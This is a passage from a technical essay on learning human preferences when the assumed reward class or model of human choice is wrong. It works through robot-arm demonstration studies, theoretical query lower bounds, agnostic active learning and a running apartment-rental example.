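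To keep the calculation manageable, the robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compares each demonstration with 1,500 sample motions. It scales each set of weights to length one, because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions.

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a real robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's belief was spread almost evenly over all the weights, with most of the probability on the lowest values of β.

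The robot failed to detect the problem in a variant with a different starting position. Some motions that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and one of these led the robot to conclude with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Motions that did not avoid the laptop gave low confidence, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation but did not eliminate it.

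For corrections during a task, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows by the same amount, and sets β in inverse proportion to the extra effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup nearer the table, so β is high. A hard sideways push that also lowers the cup slightly is inefficient, which suggests the person wanted something else. The robot then scales down its update according to the probability that none of its features explains the push.

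In a second study, 12 people corrected either the height of the cup or its tilt, and the robot sometimes lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β could discount a push but could not learn the feature. It still ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned fully from every push. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants also reported significantly less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

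### Carelessness or a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence cannot distinguish a wrong hypothesis class from a wrong model of how people choose. For example, they asked people to demonstrate keeping the cup close to the table, a feature the robot had. By the robot's definition, the best motion drops the cup to the table at once and slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor one, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the right weights clearly.

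More data does not always separate the two causes. Suppose the letting site estimates k as well as w, and asks half its questions from each starting flat with random values of t. For the tenant who multiplies, the best fit is w = 0.5 and k of about 4, well below the tenant's actual consistency of 10. A careless tenant who weights space and quiet equally, with k = 4, would produce the same fit. In both cases the site's belief narrows around one weight as answers accumulate, unlike the spread-out belief the robot formed about the people keeping the cup away from their bodies.

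High confidence can also mislead. If every question comes from the roomy flat, the fit for the tenant who multiplies is w = 0.2 with k at its full value of 10, which gives the site no sign of a problem.

The site can tell these two tenants apart with the earlier test, which repeats an offer and then changes the starting flat. At t = 0.5 from the roomy flat, the careless tenant accepts half the time, and the one who multiplies accepts 5 per cent of the time. The probability of five refusals in a row is 3 per cent for the careless tenant and 78 per cent for the other. From the quiet flat, the careless tenant still accepts half the time, but the other now accepts 95 per cent of the time. This change with the starting flat points to something systematic, perhaps a missing feature or a mistaken belief like the one about the railway.

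## What no method can guarantee when every reward in the class is wrong

Changing the starting flat can show that no weighted sum fits the tenant, but not how well a learner restricted to weighted sums could still do. Several theorems answer this for all methods. They differ in how large a mismatch they allow and in whether the learner must choose a good option, predict the person's answers or recover the reward.

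### A class that is almost right

Even if some weighted sum is within ε of the person's true reward on every option, a modest number of questions may not be enough to find an option within about ε of the best. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* for a program that learns to act over a series of H steps. Linear functions of d features can approximate the value of every policy to within an error of order √(H/d), and the learner may still need a number of runs exponential in H.

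*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a simpler problem, where a learner must choose one of k options. The learner knows every option's features and can ask for any option's exact value. In the hard case, one option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The feature vectors all have length one and are nearly at right angles, with the inner product of any two between −ε and ε.

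If the weights are the valuable option's feature list, the weighted sum is 1 for that option and between −ε and ε for every other option, so it is within ε of the true reward everywhere. The same holds whichever option is valuable, so the features don't reveal which one it is. The learner has to try the options one by one, which takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average.

A space with d dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. For some sets of features, a learner that must find an option within δ of the best, with δ larger than ε, therefore needs at least

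½·exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries on average. With 1,000 features and δ = 2ε, that is about 18 trillion. With six features the formula gives less than one, so the barrier matters only when there are many features.

The learner needs far fewer queries if it accepts a larger error. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for any set of d features, 4d·log log d + 16 well-chosen queries are enough to find an option within just over 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With 1,000 features, that is about 7,700 queries and an error of about 91ε.

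The factor √d comes from extrapolation. The learner queries a few options, fits weights by least squares and uses them to predict the rest. Each observed value may differ from the weighted sum by up to ε, and a prediction can magnify these errors. If the letting site rates two flats that differ only by 0.1 in space, it divides the difference in their ratings by 0.1 to get the weight on space. That difference can be wrong by 2ε, so the weight can be wrong by 20ε. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem shows how to choose options spread out enough to keep the magnification to about √d.

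Lattimore and colleagues also show how to calculate the magnification for a particular list. For a chosen set of q options, let λ be the largest factor by which the size of a weighted sum anywhere on the list can exceed its largest size on the chosen options. If the q options are chosen to make λ as small as possible, q queries can guarantee an error of at most just over ε(1 + 2λ) on every option, but cannot guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ).

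At the letting site, a weighted sum is largest in absolute value at a corner of the square of possible scores, so rating the flats at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives λ = 1 and predictions accurate to within about 3ε. If a tenant's reward is within 0.02 of a weighted sum, every prediction is accurate to within about 0.06. But for the tenant who multiplies space by quiet, the closest weighted sum, (x₁ + x₂)/3, is off by one third, which makes 3ε as wide as the whole scale from 0 to 1.

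These theorems count queries about values, but they also imply lower bounds for comparisons. A learner can answer any comparison by querying two values, so any method that needs T comparisons can be turned into one that needs 2T values. The number of comparisons is therefore at least half the lower bound for values, which is still about nine trillion comparisons in the example with 1,000 features. A comparison between two worthless options ends in a tie and rules out only those two.

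The upper bound does not carry over to comparisons in the same way, because they do not reveal values. The ratings in the first polyhedral surveys are closer to what the bound requires. A learner that only makes comparisons can still avoid discarding the closest weighted sum if it knows ε. When the person prefers x to y, that sum cannot rate y more than 2ε above x, so the learner should discard only weights that rate y higher than that. With the hard features, this learner still has to search the options one by one.

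The barrier applies to the option the learner picks. In the hard case, predicting zero for every option is almost always right, but it doesn't identify which one to choose. Lattimore and colleagues note that a learner trained on n random options has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε² on other options drawn the same way, so the number of features does not multiply ε in this setting.

How often features are this unhelpful is debatable. Du and colleagues write that almost all feature extractors produce a hard case in their construction. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) counters that the features in the hard example are uninformative, even though they allow an accurate approximation. Both claims can be true, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, but designers rarely choose features at random. They usually try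 to give similar flats similar scores, so that the value of one flat is evidence about the value of another.

### Predicting as well as the best reward in the class

An agnostic guarantee holds however large the mismatch is. If the best reward in the class mispredicts a fraction ν of all pairs, the learner has to find one that mispredicts at most ν + ε. When the answers are truthful and the true reward is in the class, the number of questions can grow as slowly as log(1/ε). For the agnostic problem, Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, cite a lower bound on the number of questions of order d·(ν/ε)², where d is the VC dimension. Kääriäinen proved an early form of this bound, and Beygelzimer and colleagues later added the factor d.

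The term (ν/ε)² arises because it takes many tosses to identify a slightly unfair coin. Suppose a class contains two rewards that agree with each other and with the person on 79 per cent of pairs. On the other 21 per cent, the rewards disagree, and the person sides with the first reward 52.4 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the learner's features. The first reward then mispredicts 10 per cent of all pairs and the second mispredicts 11 per cent.

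To get within less than one percentage point of the best reward, the learner must identify the better of the two. Only the disputed pairs are informative, and each answer is like a toss of a coin that lands heads 52.4 per cent of the time. Identifying the better reward with 95 per cent reliability takes about 1,200 tosses. Choosing among the disputed pairs does not help, because the learner cannot tell them apart. If the gap between the rewards is half a percentage point, the learner needs about 4,500 tosses, whereas bisection needs only one more question to halve its interval.

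Active learning still needs fewer questions than asking about random pairs, which would take about 5,700 because only 21 per cent of them are disputed. In general, the coin's bias is about ε/(4ν) when ε is much smaller than ν, and the number of tosses grows as one over the square of the bias. If ν and ε are both 10 per cent, about 25 tosses are enough. A learner may therefore improve quickly until its excess error is about as large as the error of the best reward, and slowly after that. The factor d appears when rewards in the class can disagree in d separate groups of pairs, each with its own coin.

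Balcan and colleagues designed an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active", that does not discard the best reward because of a single answer. It works in rounds:

1. Draw random pairs from those on which the surviving rewards disagree, and ask about them.
2. Use the answers to calculate an upper and a lower limit on the error rate of each reward.
3. Discard a reward only if its lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
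4. Keep asking until the surviving rewards agree on at least half of the previously disputed pairs, then start the next round.

With high probability, any reward that A² returns is within ε of the best, whatever the reason for the contradictory answers. According to Price and Zhou, the logarithmic query count for a class with one unknown cut-off, such as the letting site's w, requires ε to exceed 16ν. For the tenant who multiplies, ν is one twelfth, so ε would have to exceed 133 per cent. With enough answers to random pairs, A² would still end up near the best weight, 0.5, but this theorem does not guarantee that it would do so quickly.

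Balcan and colleagues also point out that A² can sometimes find a nearly optimal hypothesis with fewer answers than are needed to estimate that hypothesis's error rate. A learner may therefore know that it has nearly the best reward in its class without knowing how accurate that reward is.

Price and Zhou's algorithm uses close to the fewest possible questions for each class and each distribution of pairs. It gives every hypothesis a weight and multiplies that weight by e^(−1/5), about 0.82, after each wrong prediction. It draws its questions at random from a set of informative ones, because a few badly placed departures from the class could mislead it every time if it always asked the single most informative question.

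If some method can reach an error of order ν with m questions, Price and Zhou's algorithm can do so with O(m·log N) questions, where N is the number of hypotheses. They prove that finding a strategy that always avoids the logarithmic factor is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. Their guarantee requires ε to be at least a constant multiple of ν, so the lower bound still applies. The algorithm must also know how often each pair occurs in the distribution used to evaluate the learner.

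Even a learner that achieves the agnostic goal may choose badly. For the tenant who multiplies, the weight that predicts best still does not rank the balanced flat first.

### What it costs to widen the class

A wider class lowers ν but can make learning much slower. Zilberstein and colleagues prove their exponential lower bound for monotone utilities, which never fall when a score rises, in a narrow setting. Two people have utilities of 0 or 1, and the learner must find, with probability at least two thirds, a profile of length one with exactly the highest total utility.

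The proof uses profiles of length one that have the same score on half of the features and zero on the rest. There are 20 such profiles with six features and 184,756 with twenty. Each person has a private list of these profiles and gives a utility of 1 to any profile that scores at least as high on every feature as one on their list. Raising any score makes a profile longer, so among profiles of length one, only those on the list have a utility of 1.

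A profile worth 1 to both people exists only if their lists overlap. Checking for overlap is the set disjointness problem, which takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries. That number is exponential in the number of features. Each answer of "A", "B" or "too close to call" carries at most 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons must also be exponential.

The difficulty is finding something both people accept. If the learner may ask about profiles of any length, about d comparisons are enough to find a profile on one person's list. The learner starts with a profile that has full marks on every feature and sets one feature at a time to zero. After each change, it compares the new profile with the all-zero profile and restores the feature if the person no longer prefers the new profile. The features that still have full marks at the end identify a profile on the list.

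If the learner can ask only about profiles of length one, as in the transplant survey, learning a single person's preferences can be just as hard. Someone with one entry on their list is like the list with one valuable option, and each comparison tests at most two candidates. Twenty features could require about 92,000 comparisons, but six require only about ten, so the construction does not rule out using a wider class for the six transplant measures. The construction also depends on utilities that jump from 0 to 1, and the theorem does not cover a learner that needs only a nearly optimal profile.

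### Finding the best option without learning a reward

Some assumptions weaker than a weighted sum still make learning fast. One is that preferences are convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as x, then so is any mixture of them. Scheinberg and Xiong state this condition on the preferences themselves, without assuming that a reward function exists. The tenant who multiplies space by quiet has convex preferences, because the flats at least as good as a given flat lie on or above a curve x₁·x₂ = c, and so does any mixture of two of them.

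Their method starts from one option and compares it with close neighbours to find the direction in which the options get worse fastest. It then moves the opposite way and repeats. Let D be the distance from the first option to the best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of d·D²/ε² comparisons are enough to find an option that the person likes as much as some option within ε of the best. The proof also assumes that preferences vary smoothly and restricts how they behave near the optimum.

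Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, study a person whose dissatisfaction is a smooth convex function of d adjustable settings. They measure the required accuracy by A = L·R²/ε, where L bounds how quickly the slope changes, R bounds the distance from the starting point to the best settings, and ε is the allowed excess over the minimum dissatisfaction. When A is larger than d², about d² comparisons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They credit this bound to Zhang and Li and give their own proof.

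The method cuts a region of possible settings instead of a region of weights:

1. Find the centre of gravity of the region.
2. Estimate the direction in which dissatisfaction rises fastest there, using comparisons with nearby settings.
3. Discard the half of the region that lies in that direction.
4. Repeat, keeping the best centre so far.

The proof reuses the volume argument. Smoothness ensures that a small ball of good settings surrounds the optimum. As long as the current centre is not good enough, convexity places that whole ball on the side the learner keeps. The proof requires the person's preferences to have the assumed shape, but it does not require their reward to belong to a class with a fixed list of weights.

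For six settings and A = 1,000, the proof allows 69 rounds of 117 comparisons, or about 8,000 in total. When A is below d², Richtárik and Mahran have a faster method that needs about d·√A comparisons. They show, again using a lower bound for values, that no method can do much better in either range.

Eight thousand questions are too many for a person to answer, and many would be about near-ties, where the guarantee for majority votes fails. A letting site also cannot invent a slightly quieter flat whenever it needs one. And if a tenant likes very roomy flats and very quiet flats but nothing in between, their preferences are not convex, and a cut may remove their favourite.

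A method that only looks for an optimum avoids the question of whether the reward is in the class, but it returns a single option and has to ask new questions when the available options change. Zilberstein and colleagues make a similar point: when a method chooses an option by limiting the person's possible regret, its guarantee holds for one set of options and may fail when the set changes, whereas accurate weights can be reused.

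### Small errors in the model of the person

A learner can also have the right class of rewards but a wrong model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in this model can, in the worst case, cause a very large error in the reward inferred from demonstrations. For any data set, any assumed model and any positive limit on the model's error, they construct a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by no more than that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two rewards in the class.

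Hong and colleagues change the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If actions vary continuously, a very narrow spike of extra probability at one action hardly affects the overall distribution. But the learner's fit depends entirely on the probabilities of the observed actions, so the spikes can move the best-fitting reward almost anywhere. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. The construction also does not carry over to comparisons, because they have only two or three possible answers and a spike at one of them cannot be narrow.

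Their second theorem gives a condition that rules this out. The model must be strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward's parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

Under the assumed model, the fitted reward explains the data at least as well as the true one. With enough data, its advantage in fit cannot exceed the divergence, because no model predicts the person better than their actual choice probabilities do. Strong log-concavity then implies that a small difference in fit means a small distance between the two rewards.

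The size of c depends on the questions as well as the person. In the letting site's model, where a tenant accepts an offer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(w − t))), c is about 4.5 if every test value is within 0.3 of every possible weight. A divergence of 0.01 then limits the typical error in w to about 0.07. If test values can be as far as 1 from the possible weights, c falls to about 0.0045 and the limit rises to 2.1, which is too large to be useful when the weight is between 0 and 1. A tenant's answer to such a distant offer is almost certain, so it gives little information about w.

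Hong and colleagues tested these ideas in small grid worlds and a game called Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and a bias derived from real human demonstrations. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is encouraging for models of how people choose, but both theorems assume that the true reward is in the class, so they do not cover the tenant who multiplies, for whom no true w exists.

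*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a mismatch to be harmless under three common models of behaviour. People act optimally in the first model and choose with different kinds of randomness in the other two. One version of the conditions requires the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and another requires it to be close by a numerical measure.

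A wrong value for the consistency factor k can be harmless. If a learner allows weights of any size and assumes k = 1 for a person whose k is really 10, it will fit weights ten times too large, but these still rank every option correctly. By contrast, Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options the person was choosing between can be catastrophic. If the letting site has no record that flat B was already taken, it may infer that the tenant disliked the flat.

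The learner cannot reliably avoid the problem by inferring the model of the person from the same answers. Someone who always picks the better option under a reward r gives the same answers as someone who always picks the worse option under −r. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such degenerate solutions. The designer has to assume something about how choices relate to preferences.

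### Poor estimates that lead to good choices

The limits on choosing well are worst cases, and a learner with a badly wrong class may still pick the best option every time. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two options whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The learner models the rewards as 3θ and θ for some unknown number θ. The closest such pair, 28.5 and 9.5, still ranks the better option first, even though it is off by 8.5 on both options and their true rewards differ by only 2.

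Fitting θ to the first option alone gives 20/3, and fitting it to the second alone gives 18. Whatever mix of the two the learner observes, its least-squares estimate lies between these numbers. The estimate is therefore always positive, so the learner correctly ranks the first option higher, even though its estimates of the options' values are poor.

The general condition works in the same way. With d weights, take any d options for which exactly one choice of weights reproduces the true rewards. If the weights found this way always rank the truly best option first, then so does the least-squares fit to any mix of observations, because that fit is an average of those weights. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard learning algorithms then lose a total of order √T over T rounds, whereas in the worst case the loss from misspecification grows in proportion to T. They also extend the idea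 to some problems with several steps.

The condition depends on the available options as well as the person. Suppose the tenant who multiplies the two scores can choose among flats at (0.7, 0.7), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), with true rewards of 0.49, 0.27 and 0.16. Weights that match any two of these rewards exactly rank the first flat highest, so a learner that sees ratings will recommend that flat whatever mix of flats it observes.

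A new option, a quiet flat at (0.3, 0.9), is worth 0.27 to the tenant. Ratings of the first two flats imply weights of 0.1 on space and 0.6 on quiet, which give the quiet flat a value of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the balanced flat. A learner that had only those two ratings would therefore wrongly recommend the quiet flat. A single new option can break the condition, and a designer cannot check it in advance without knowing the true rewards.
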